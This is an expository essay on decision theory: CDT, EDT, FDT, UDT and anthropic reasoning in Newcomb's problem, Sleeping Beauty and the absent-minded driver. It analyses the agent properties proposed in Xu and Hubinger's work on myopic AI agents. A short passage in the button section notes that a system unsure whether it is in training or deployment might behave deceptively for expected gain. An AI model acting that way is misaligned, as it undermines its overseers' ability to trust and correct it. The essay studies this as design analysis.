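FDT and UDT agents don't cooperate with everyone. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, an essay written to correct the belief that they do, describes a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the agent does, so an FDT or UDT agent defects and gets 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000. It also takes both boxes if someone has filled them without regard to what it would choose. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate for the agent to one-box, but the contents must depend at least slightly on the agent's later choice.

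The essay allows an exception that depends on which other opponents the agent might have met. Suppose 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with rocks. With the payoffs from the copy dilemma, an agent that defects against rocks gets 1,001,000 from each rock but at most 1,000 from anyone else, which averages 101,000. An agent that cooperates with every opponent gets 1,000,000 each time. An agent that chooses by its prior will therefore cooperate when it meets a rock, while a CDT agent will defect against every opponent. On these payoffs, the agent that chooses by its prior would cooperate with rocks even if only one opponent in 500 cooperated conditionally.

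So FDT and UDT agents lack Xu and Hubinger's first property, but they cooperate only when it benefits them. This requires the other party's choice to depend on the same computation as their own, or on a prediction of that computation.

### The button as a deal between time steps

The button game from *Open Problems with Myopia* has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The 1 that an agent gains by pressing corresponds to the thousand dollars, and avoiding the 10 it loses if its predecessor presses corresponds to the million. The break-even formula gives ½(1 + 1/10) = 0.55, as before.

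A CDT agent therefore presses, while an FDT or UDT agent that expects its predecessor to reason exactly as it does gains 9 by refraining. If a fixed script had run the previous episode, the FDT or UDT agent would also press, whatever the script had done, just as it would defect against the rock.

In the copy dilemma the twins benefit each other, but in the button case each agent benefits only its successor. The first agent has no predecessor, so if it knows that it is first, it gains nothing by refraining and presses. Suppose every agent knows its number and asks only what its function should return on that number, which is how FDT's 2017 formula works if we take it strictly. The second agent can work out that the first pressed, so it presses too and gets −9 rather than −10. The third can work out that the second pressed, and so on, so every agent presses.

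The deal holds if the agents can't tell which episode they are in. It can also hold if they choose one policy for all the episodes, as UDT 1.1 agents do, and give weight to every episode when they compare policies. An agent might also see its answers for neighbouring episodes as closely linked, since the same reasoning produces them. But Xu and Hubinger's worry applies most clearly to agents that receive the same input each time.

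### "Why aren't you rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, they leave with $990,000 on average, while two-boxers leave with $11,000. One-boxers ask why two-boxers do so much worse if two-boxing is rational.

Two-boxers ask you to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever she saw, she would want you to take both boxes, because together they hold 1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Every one-boxer, they argue, could have left with another 1,000. Two-boxers still end up poorer than one-boxers, and their standard reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. On this view, two-boxers faced an empty opaque box, and taking both boxes was the best they could do.

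Some problems can be designed to reward bad theories. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that follow the rule of always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would adopt the rule for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem is different, because the predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, however they reach that decision. They also point out that the alphabetical rule does badly in most other problems, which is a separate reason to call it irrational. Someone who calls one-boxing irrational without a separate reason is assuming what they need to prove.

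This is a good answer to the charge that the problem is rigged, but a causal theorist doesn't need that charge. She only needs the fact that the two groups faced different boxes. Most two-boxers had an empty box in front of them and would have got nothing by taking it alone. Whether that excuses them depends on whether we should hold the contents fixed when we judge the choice, and CDT and FDT already differ on that. So the difference in wealth can't settle the dispute by itself.

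Causal theorists also argue by analogy with the smoking lesion, a case in which smoking is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it. They say one-boxing can't fill the box, just as refraining from smoking can't remove the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent would itself treat the two cases differently. If it could bind itself in advance, it would commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes her prediction, but it wouldn't commit to refraining from smoking before any cancer spreads. This does show that the cases differ, but the difference may only be that the commitment comes early enough to affect the prediction and the choice between the boxes comes too late.

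Critics of CDT have a stronger case in the copy dilemma, because there is no predictor that CDT's defenders can accuse of rewarding anyone. Suppose the twins are deterministic programs running on identical inputs. Unless something malfunctions, they will make the same choice, so two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible. A CDT agent still counts those two outcomes when it calculates the value of each act. If it is 90% confident that its twin will defect, it values cooperating at 100,000 and defecting at 101,000. Yet it knows while deciding that it will get 1,000,000 if it cooperates and 1,000 if it defects.

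A causal theorist can reply that these figures measure what each act would bring about and are not forecasts, and Lewis insisted that an agent should use unconditional credences for that purpose. She can add that in a deterministic world every option an agent rejects was impossible, given its program and inputs, so deliberation always involves imagining things that can't happen. The reply is consistent, but the agent still ends up 999,000 poorer than a cooperating twin because it relied on a comparison with outcomes it knew to be impossible. This seems to be the hardest case for CDT as an account of rational choice, though for their purposes Xu and Hubinger wanted the agent to defect here.

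### Predictors that someone could build

Newcomb's problem usually features a predictor with mysterious powers, and Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people haven't considered the problem in concrete terms. His own predictor uses only statistics, sorting people into categories by ordinary facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It works as long as one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others, as most human habits are. To collect the data, the organisers would have to convince a first group of people that an accurate predictor already existed, observe their choices, and adjust the accuracy they claimed until the claim was true. Neal regards this as costly and unethical but not far-fetched.

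There is a little evidence that such prediction could work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a small-stakes version of the problem after a series of prisoner's dilemmas. Participants were told that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

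In one of Neal's worked examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% would. The predictor always fills the opaque box for people in the second category, and does so at random 13.9% of the time for people in the first. This makes it right about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT and CDT part ways. The average winnings follow from these figures:

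| | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|
| First category | 139,000 | 140,000 |
| Second category | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Everyone | about 770,000 | about 231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers get 1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer overall only because 11 in 15 of them belong to the second category, where the box is always full. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It greatly weakens the argument from riches when applied to this predictor, because the one-boxers' extra money comes from the category they were already in.

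EDT and CDT conflict here only if participants don't know their category or how the predictor treats people in it. A participant who knew these facts would learn nothing more about the box from her own choice, so even an EDT agent would take both boxes. Neal argues that this prevents a conflict in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer that her opaque box is empty before she chooses.

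When the participant doesn't know these things, Neal still favours taking both boxes. Her choice and the prediction are correlated because they share causes, such as her upbringing, her schooling or the books she has read. He argues that if she knew exactly how those causes worked, she would clearly do best to take both boxes, whatever the details were. She should therefore take both even when she doesn't know the details. He suspects that people find this hard to see because there are so many possible causes, whereas the smoking case involves only one, a lesion.

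The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects that last step. He argues that the participant's act is a sign of what is in the box only until she learns about the causes, so she faces two different problems and can reasonably choose differently in them. Assuming otherwise would beg the question against EDT. Neal responds with a version of the smoking case in which the lesion affects how people make decisions rather than how much they want to smoke. An EDT agent would apparently pay for a test for the lesion and then smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational, and it is certainly awkward, because the agent could have smoked without paying.

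Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, which has no individual predictions at all. The predictor estimates what proportion of a population would one-box. It fills everyone's opaque box if the proportion is above half and leaves everyone's empty if it is below. Participants know only that the proportion is one of two figures, say 80% or 20%. A participant who thinks these equally likely, and regards herself as typical, should put the probability of a full box, given that she one-boxes, at

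(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

An EDT agent one-boxes, as it would if an individual predictor were right 80% of the time. But the "Why aren't you rich?" objection, that two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers, doesn't apply here. If one participant's box is full, so is everyone else's, so two-boxers always leave with 1,000 more than the one-boxers in the same group.

An FDT agent would usually take both boxes here too, because the predictor hasn't modelled it and the contents don't depend on its decision function. The exception is when many others in the population run the same function. Suppose 20% of people follow FDT, while 40% one-box and 40% two-box for other reasons. If the FDT agents' function returns "one box", 60% of people one-box and every box is full. If it returns "two boxes", only 40% one-box and every box is empty. The FDT agents therefore one-box and get 1,000,000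 each, while any CDT agents among the two-boxers get 1,001,000. A UDT agent's choice in the ordinary case is less clear, because the agent would have to judge whether its own output is evidence about people who run quite different algorithms.

Neal thinks the prisoner's dilemma between two people is closer to the impersonal problem than to the standard one. In his version the players are two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. If Sue's choice predicts Alice's only because they are the same sort of person, it predicts any similar embezzler's choice equally well. Neal calculates that even this weak connection would lead Alice to cooperate if she followed EDT, unless her prior knowledge were equivalent to having seen about 1,000 such people choose, half of them each way. But if someone paired embezzlers at random, the cooperators would end up 1,000 worse off on average than the defectors, so Neal thinks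 Alice should defect.

That reasoning doesn't carry over to exact copies. An exact copy always makes the same choice as the agent, so there is no group of pairs in which defectors do 1,000 better than cooperators. Nobody can copy a human being so exactly, and Neal thinks near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating the person's thoughts, in which case he would take one box. But a predictor could copy a digital participant and its artificial surroundings, and run the copy first to get a perfect prediction. Neal leaves open whether an AI in that position should choose as a human should.

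## What happens if the agent may itself be the simulation?

A CDT agent takes both boxes because it is sure that its choice comes too late to affect what the opaque box holds. But the predictor may work by simulating the agent, and the simulation faces the same boxes and thinks the same thoughts. The simulation's choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the opaque box, so an agent that can't tell whether it is the simulation can't be sure that its choice comes too late.

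Lewis proposed to predict his own choice with a replica of himself, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis didn't notice he might be the replica. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson does consider this possibility in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He points out that you could base your choice on anything, even whether the name of an obscure childhood friend had an odd or even number of letters. To predict such choices reliably, a predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of you. You might be that copy, in which case your choice would affect the box in an ordinary causal way. Aaronson says this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

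Neal made a version of the argument in 2006 and gives it in much more detail in his 2026 paper. He doubts that a predictor relying on statistics could be right 99.99% of the time, because a participant's choice might depend on whether an old memory comes back or a pencil breaks halfway through a sum. To foresee this, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, along with the room. Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A good enough simulation would then be conscious, and it couldn't tell from its own thoughts that it wasn't the real participant.

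He assumes a nearly perfect predictor for the sake of argument and doesn't claim that anyone could build one. Quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it, and he expects some people would choose differently from even a very good simulation of them.

### One chance in 1,001

Let q be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it wants the real participant to end up with as much money as possible, whichever of the two it is. If it is the real participant, one-boxing costs 1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in 1,000,000, which the real participant will collect. Neither figure depends on what the other one chooses. A CDT agent therefore takes one box when

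q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,

which means when q is above 1,000 ÷ 1,001,000, or 1/1001.

| Credence in being the simulation | Expected gain from one-boxing, by CDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 |
| 1/1001 | 0 |
| 1% | 9,010 |
| 25% | 249,250 |
| 50% | 499,500 |

Neal uses a credence of 50%, since there is one real participant and one simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the same figure of 499,500. One-boxing doesn't require the two possibilities to be equally likely, because the agent takes both boxes only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the real participant.

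The sum contains no correlation between the two choices, so this is ordinary causal reasoning. An EDT agent also one-boxes here, but it values doing so at nearly 999,000 if the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal explains that CDT's figure is only half as large because two instances of the agent face the decision, and each counts only what its own choice causes. An FDT agent would also get 999,000, because it supposes that the simulation's choice and its own change together. According to Cooper and colleagues, a CDT agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which instance it is, while an FDT agent treats itself as influencing both at once.

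Neal concludes that FDT is unnecessary in this case, since CDT already gives the answer FDT was meant to give. He leaves open whether a simulation could be too faithful to count as mere statistics but not faithful enough to be conscious. FDT and CDT might still disagree in that case.

The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is the simulation or the real participant. If a CDT agent could notice flaws in the simulation, it would take one box when it noticed them and both boxes otherwise. The real participant would then take both boxes and get the million plus the extra thousand, so the predictor would have been wrong.

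Someone who rejects functionalism may reply that a simulation would have no inner life, so anyone who is conscious can be sure of being real. In that case Neal would treat the simulation like a statistical prediction and take both boxes. But a faithful simulation would reason the same way, claim to be conscious, and choose both boxes. The predictor would then leave the opaque box empty. That doesn't refute the reply, but people who rely on it will get only 1,000.

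### Predictors that simulate only sometimes

The predictor can also be much less accurate without changing CDT's answer. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box at random, so it is right 75% of the time overall. The agent's credence that it is the simulation should be either 1/4 or 1/3, depending on a disputed rule for dividing credence among copies. Both values are hundreds of times higher than the threshold, so a CDT agent one-boxes either way.

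Cooper and colleagues also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor never runs a simulation, because whether something counts as you should perhaps depend only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction matches what you do. This would extend the result to every accurate predictor, but it is harder to believe. Neal's statistical predictor looks up facts such as a participant's birthplace, and it is hard to see what in that process could be wondering which boxes to take. Still, the threshold is so low that a CDT agent with even a 1% credence in the suggestion might have to act on it.

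### Whose money does the simulation care about?

The analysis so far assumes that the simulation wants the real participant to be rich. Suppose instead that each instance cares only about what it receives itself. The simulation receives nothing whatever it chooses, and the predictor will presumably switch it off soon afterwards. The agent's choice then affects its own payoff only if it is real, so two-boxing is better by (1 − q) × 1,000 for every q below 1, and the argument for one-boxing no longer works.

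A little concern for the real participant is enough to restore it. If the agent, when simulated, gives the real participant's money a weight w between 0 and 1, one-boxing wins when

q × w × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000.

With q at 50%, w only has to exceed 0.001.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulation not to care about the real participant, since it thinks almost exactly as the real participant does and is never sure that it isn't the real participant. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent. What "me" refers to changes from minute to minute, so an agent that cared only about "me", and not about others very like it, would have no reason to care about its future self. Since choices can only affect the future, it would then have no selfish reason to choose anything.

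This argument is persuasive about people, but Xu and Hubinger set out to design agents that care nothing for their future selves. Their time-limited myopic agent still has a reason to press the button, because it receives the +1 within the present episode. That preference doesn't look incoherent. If a simulation of such an agent receives no reward of its own, the agent will take both boxes even if it is almost sure that it is the simulation.

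The same distinction matters in the dilemma between exact copies. Suppose the twins sit in identical rooms, numbered 1 and 2, and neither knows which room she is in. If each cares only about her own winnings, a CDT agent still defects, because defecting gives her another 1,000 in either room. If both cared only about the winnings of the twin in room 1, a CDT agent would cooperate. Cooperating would cost that twin 1,000 if the agent was in room 1 and bring her 1,000,000 if the agent was in room 2, again an expected gain of 499,500 at even odds. So uncertainty about which twin she is doesn't by itself make a CDT agent cooperate.

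### When several simulations vote

With one simulation, a CDT agent that cares about the real participant has a clear reason to take one box. Neal shows that the answer changes slightly if a predictor with unreliable simulations runs three of them and predicts the majority choice. He considers only variation caused by participants deliberately randomising, and assumes that all four instances take one box with the same probability p.

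The agent now has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations and a 1/4 chance of being real. If it is a simulation, its choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Its expected gain from taking one box is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000.

If every instance is certain to take one box, then p = 1 and this comes to −250. Each instance would then prefer to take both boxes, because no single simulation can change the majority. The two terms balance when p is about 0.99983, where the agent is indifferent between the two choices and so willing to randomise. The real participant then expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every instance always took one box.

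Neal cares more about the principle than the eight cents. The real and simulated participants do better here if they can choose differently, whereas one-boxers sometimes suggest that the two are in effect one person, who must make one choice.

The formula also gives −250 when p = 0. If a CDT agent expects every other instance to take both boxes, it will do the same, because one vote out of three won't fill the box. An agent that starts with this expectation will keep it and collect 1,000. With three simulations, then, a CDT agent that may be one of them can settle on one-boxing almost always, but it isn't guaranteed to.

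The difficulty is more general. Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it doesn't want to depart from it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Theodora must choose twice, and a drug makes her forget the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

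Theodora's choices follow Dorothea's loosely. On each occasion it is as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what most of them did five times out of six. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as one of seven instances, six of them simulations. Three policies turn out to be ratifiable for a CDT agent in her position:

| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
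| 0% | 2.08 |
| about 36% | 1.68 |
| about 88% | 2.19 |

CDT allows her to cooperate 88% of the time, which is the best policy she could have chosen in advance, or 36% of the time, which is the worst. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best advance policy is always ratifiable if the behaviour of everything that depends on the agent varies smoothly with the agent's policy, but that it may not be if the dependence has sudden jumps. In some problems with such jumps, CDT rejects the best policy under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions. The theory must allow that the agent may be any exact copy that might exist, and it must give no credence to being in situations that can't arise.

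### A button for agents that have lost count

The simulating predictor changes a CDT agent's choice only if the agent cares about someone who may not be itself. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example that doesn't require that concern. It changes the button so that pressing it gives −10 to every agent after step 1000 instead of to the next agent. An agent still gets +1 for pressing and cares only about its reward at the current step, but it doesn't know which step it is on.

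If the agent gives credence q to being one of the agents after step 1000, pressing is worth 1 − 10q and refraining is worth 0, so it refrains when q is above 10%. Suppose it knows how long the run lasts and thinks it is equally likely to be at any step. In a run of 1,100 steps, the chance of being after step 1000 is 9.1%, so pressing is worth about +0.09 and the agent presses. In a run of 1,200 steps, the chance is 16.7%, so pressing is worth about −0.67 and the agent refrains.

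This is causal reasoning only if the −10 also falls on the agent that presses. Xu and Hubinger's wording suggests it does, since they say the penalty goes to all agents after step 1000. If pressing harmed only agents at later steps, it could never reduce the pressing agent's own reward, so a CDT agent would press however uncertain it was. To refrain, it would have to treat its choice as evidence of what earlier agents had done, which CDT doesn't allow.

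An agent that knows it is at an early step presses, so only the uncertainty makes an agent hold back. Xu and Hubinger see a parallel in a system that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment. Such a system might behave deceptively because it expects to gain more than it loses.

### When the players' actions may be swapped

Their other example is a prisoner's dilemma between two myopic agents, Alice and Bob. The game has a 50% chance of swapping their actions, in which case each gets the reward for what the other tried to do. Xu and Hubinger argue that the agents therefore have no incentive to defect.

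As printed, their game isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma. A player whose opponent defects gets −1 whether she cooperates or defects, so defection is only weakly dominant: it is sometimes better and never worse. The result is clearer with payoffs that make defection strictly better. Let a lone defector get 2, two cooperators 1 each, two defectors −1 each, and a lone cooperator −2. If the chance of a swap is s, Alice's expected rewards are:

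| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 1 | −2(1 − s) + 2s = −2 + 4s |
| Alice defects | 2(1 − s) − 2s = 2 − 4s | −1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice does better by cooperating when 1 > 2 − 4s. If Bob defects, she does better by cooperating when −2 + 4s > −1. Both conditions simplify to s > 1/4, so when the chance of a swap exceeds 25%, cooperation dominates defection and a CDT agent cooperates whatever it expects the other player to do. At 50%, an agent that cooperates gets 1 instead of 0 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects.

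The opponent doesn't have to be a copy, or even a good reasoner. Alice would cooperate with a rock marked "defect", because a swap would give her the reward for the rock's action and give the rock the reward for hers. Xu and Hubinger compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Similarly, an agent that may end up in the other player's place may harm itself by harming that player.

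But this example is weaker evidence about CDT than the simulating predictor is. If a swap is likely enough, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is no longer the better reply to either choice. Alice may also know that she is Alice and be unsure only whether the machine will swap the actions. An agent that never reasoned about anthropic uncertainty could still account for an unreliable machine, so property 3 wouldn't necessarily stop it from cooperating.

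### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

A similar complaint applies to the simulating predictor. In Newcomb's problem, participants know that the predictor acted before they chose. Someone who may be the simulation doesn't know this. If the case isn't Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who one-boxes in it isn't a counterexample to the claim that CDT agents always two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Neal raises the objection himself and leaves open whether the scenario should still be called Newcomb's problem. He says that if participants must be certain that the boxes are already set up, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible, but if simulations are allowed, taking one box is right and CDT recommends it. He concludes that the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor doesn't support EDT over CDT.

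This argument works best for human participants, whose choices may be impossible to foresee without simulating them. A predictor that could read a simple program's code might see, without running it, that the program always takes both boxes. The prediction could still be perfect, but no simulation of the program would exist. CDT and FDT would then disagree about what the program should choose, as they do in the standard problem.

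The name also matters little to someone designing an agent. Xu and Hubinger wanted agents that always take both boxes in "Newcomb-type" problems, and a predictor that runs simulations is one of the likelier ways for an AI system to face one. A CDT agent that cares about the money outside the simulation will take both boxes against such a predictor only if it is almost certain that it isn't the simulation. They intended property 3, never reasoning about anthropic uncertainty, to provide that certainty, but said only that CDT agents "might" have this property. Their claim that CDT agents have property 1 therefore also needs a "might", except for agents that care only about what they themselves receive.

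## Which theories can do without probabilities about who one is?

Xu and Hubinger's third property is that an agent never reasons about anthropic uncertainty and always thinks it knows who it is. An agent can be neutral about who it is in two senses. It is neutral in sense A if doubt about which observer, copy or moment it is never changes what it does. It is neutral in sense B if it can decide without assigning a probability to being one instance rather than another. Property 3 requires neutrality in sense A, and a theory can be neutral in sense B without meeting that requirement.

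### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they also give her a drug that erases Monday from her memory and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the awakenings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) states the rules behind the two main answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world and treats herself as a random pick from the observers who exist in it. The probability of heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails awakenings split the other half. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what she knows. Each of the three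 possible awakenings has an ordinary probability of 1/2, so they get equal weights of 1/3. Only one of them follows heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

Philosophers call the two camps halfers and thirders, and the dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty* (Ackermans, 2024) describes two decades of heated debate and offers a new argument that everyone should be a thirder.

Armstrong turns the puzzle into a decision. Each time Beauty wakes, she may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she wants to have as much money as possible at the end. If she always buys at price x, she loses x after heads and gains 2(1 − x) after tails, because she buys twice. On Sunday that plan is worth

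½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy at any price below 67p. When she wakes, the most she will pay depends on both her decision theory and her credences:

| | SSA (tails 1/2) | SIA (tails 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50p | 67p |
| EDT | 67p | 80p |

A CDT agent considers only the coupon in front of her, so she will pay up to her credence in tails. An EDT agent treats her purchase as evidence that she also buys at the other awakening, which doubles her expected gain if the coin landed tails. An agent should count the second awakening once, either through SIA, which raises the credence in tails, or through EDT, which adds a second purchase. A CDT agent with SSA leaves it out and turns down coupons that would make her money on average. An EDT agent with SIA counts it twice, and at 75p she buys coupons that lose her 12.5p per experiment on average.

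A bookmaker can even sell the CDT halfer a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* gives an example. On Sunday she buys a bet that wins $75 on tails and loses $65 on heads, which she values at +$5. At every awakening she is offered another bet, which wins $60 after heads and loses $40 after tails. She will accept it at both tails awakenings and lose $80 in total, but she counts only the $40 she would lose on this occasion, so she values the bet at +$10. With both bets combined, she loses $5 however the coin lands.

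An EDT halfer avoids the trap by declining the later bet, which she values at −$10 because she counts both losses. The essay objects that Beauty shouldn't follow EDT, since the −$10 measures how good the news of her betting would be, not what betting would cause. A CDT thirder also declines the bet, without having to settle that dispute, because her credence of 2/3 in tails makes it worth about −$7.

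Vincent Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, found the same pattern more generally. In games where the payouts from separate decisions add up, CDT thirders maximise their expected winnings as calculated in advance, while CDT halfers sometimes don't.

### The absent-minded driver

In the coupon game, each purchase pays off separately. The absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, is harder because what the driver gains at one point depends on what he does at another.

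He has to take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The exits look alike, and by the time he reaches the second he has forgotten the first. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

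4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

Suppose he has adopted this plan and is approaching an exit. A CDT driver assumes that his choice affects only this exit and that he will follow the plan at any other. If this is the first exit, continuing brings him to the second, where he gets 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, an average of 2.

To compare the options, he also needs the probability that this is the first exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so three in every five arrivals are at the first, and SIA gives it a probability of 3/5. SSA instead splits each journey's probability equally among the exits he reaches on it. He leaves at the first exit in a third of journeys and reaches both exits in the rest, so the first exit gets 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 2/3.

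| | If this is the first exit | If this is the second exit | Value with SIA | Value with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 4/3 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 5/3 |

With SIA, the driver is indifferent between continuing and exiting, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he thought best when he set out. With SSA, he abandons it because continuing looks better. If he then adjusts p until he is indifferent again, he continues about 74% of the time, which has an expected payoff of 1.316 at the outset, slightly less than the original plan's 1.333.

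So CDT isn't neutral in sense B. The driver can't apply it without a probability of being at the first exit, and CDT doesn't supply one.

SIA suits CDT for a reason that shows up in the algebra. For a driver whose plan is p, SIA makes continuing better than exiting by

(4 − 6p) ÷ (1 + p).

The numerator of this fraction is the rate at which the plan's value rises with p, and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach. The driver at the wheel therefore wants to continue exactly when a slightly higher p would have improved the plan, and at the best p he wants no change. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that this relation holds for every one-player game with such lapses of memory.

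The driver must be able to randomise, though. If he can't, he will want to do the opposite of whatever he planned. Suppose he has always planned to exit. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that CDT considers a single change of mind. He would continue at the first exit, the only one his plan could have brought him to, and then take the second. With the payoffs here, he would expect 4 from the change. If he has always planned to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so he values exiting at 2 and continuing at 1.

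An EDT driver treats his choice at one exit as evidence of his choice at the other. With SSA credences, he values each probability p of continuing at 4p − 3p², as he did before setting out, and chooses p = 2/3. With SIA credences, journeys that reach both exits get double weight. He then values p at (8p − 6p²) ÷ (1 + p) and continues only 53% of the time, which has an expected value of 1.275 before he sets out.

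### How far the pairings go

Cooper and colleagues credit Piccione and Rubinstein with the general result for CDT: if outcomes depend on the agent only through exact copies, an agent with SIA credences never has a reason to depart from the plan that was best in advance. Tewolde and colleagues prove the corresponding result for EDT and trace both pairings to earlier work, including papers by the philosopher Ray Briggs in 2010 and by Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2022.

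Tewolde and colleagues pair EDT with "double halving", which keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Under plain SSA, she starts with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each tails awakening, so ruling out Tuesday raises heads to 2/3. A bookmaker can exploit that change by selling her one bet on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2, and another on Monday. SSA gives the same result as double halving if Beauty counts herself only among observers who have exactly her present information. The driver has the same information at both exits, so the rules agree in his case.

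Even the right pairing of decision theory and credences doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, a player can win 5 by choosing left at one point and right at the next, but she can't tell the points apart. If she plans to choose a third option, worth 0, changing her choice at only one point won't win the 5. A CDT agent with SIA credences therefore has no reason to abandon that plan, although randomising equally between left and right would be worth 1.25. An EDT agent with double halving sees the benefit of changing at both points and rejects the plan. But EDT can also settle on a plan worth only 1 in the same game.

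EDT faces a further difficulty. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which EDT agents accept a losing set of bets whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires Beauty's act to be evidence about what she does at awakenings where her information is different but "symmetric". Tewolde and colleagues' definition of EDT avoids this result by assuming that her act is evidence only about points where her information is exactly the same. That restriction looks convenient, because an agent that treats its reasoning as evidence about a copy with identical information has little reason to ignore a copy whose information differs only in some irrelevant detail.

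### Deciding without the probabilities

An EDT agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a CDT agent using SIA, so nobody can work out from Beauty's purchases which probabilities she holds. Armstrong therefore doesn't take the results above as support for SIA, though someone who accepts CDT might. He thinks the usual arguments for having a definite probability also fail here. How often Beauty is right about the coin, for instance, depends on whether one counts awakenings or experiments.

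Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) leaves out probabilities about who one is. An ADT agent uses the ordinary probability of each world, its own utility function, and the fact that identical copies will decide alike. Beauty's Sunday calculation, 1 − 1.5x, uses only these. She can commit on Sunday to buying below 67p. Armstrong argues that she should buy at the same prices even if she came into existence only on waking, because how a problem arose shouldn't affect the choice.

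Armstrong extends this to agents that aren't identical by using "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the choices that two agents can jointly make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. Identical twins who believe they will choose alike do choose alike. If they believe they will choose differently, they still reason in the same way and choose alike, so the belief is false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given the linking. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should share the gains.

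He calls ADT the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. A UDT driver likewise compares values of p, finds that 2/3 is best, and continues with that probability at any exit he meets, without asking which exit it is. An FDT agent following the 2017 formula doesn't need to ask which exit it is at either, because it evaluates each output of its function wherever that function runs and never conditions on what it has observed. The three theories are therefore neutral in sense B.

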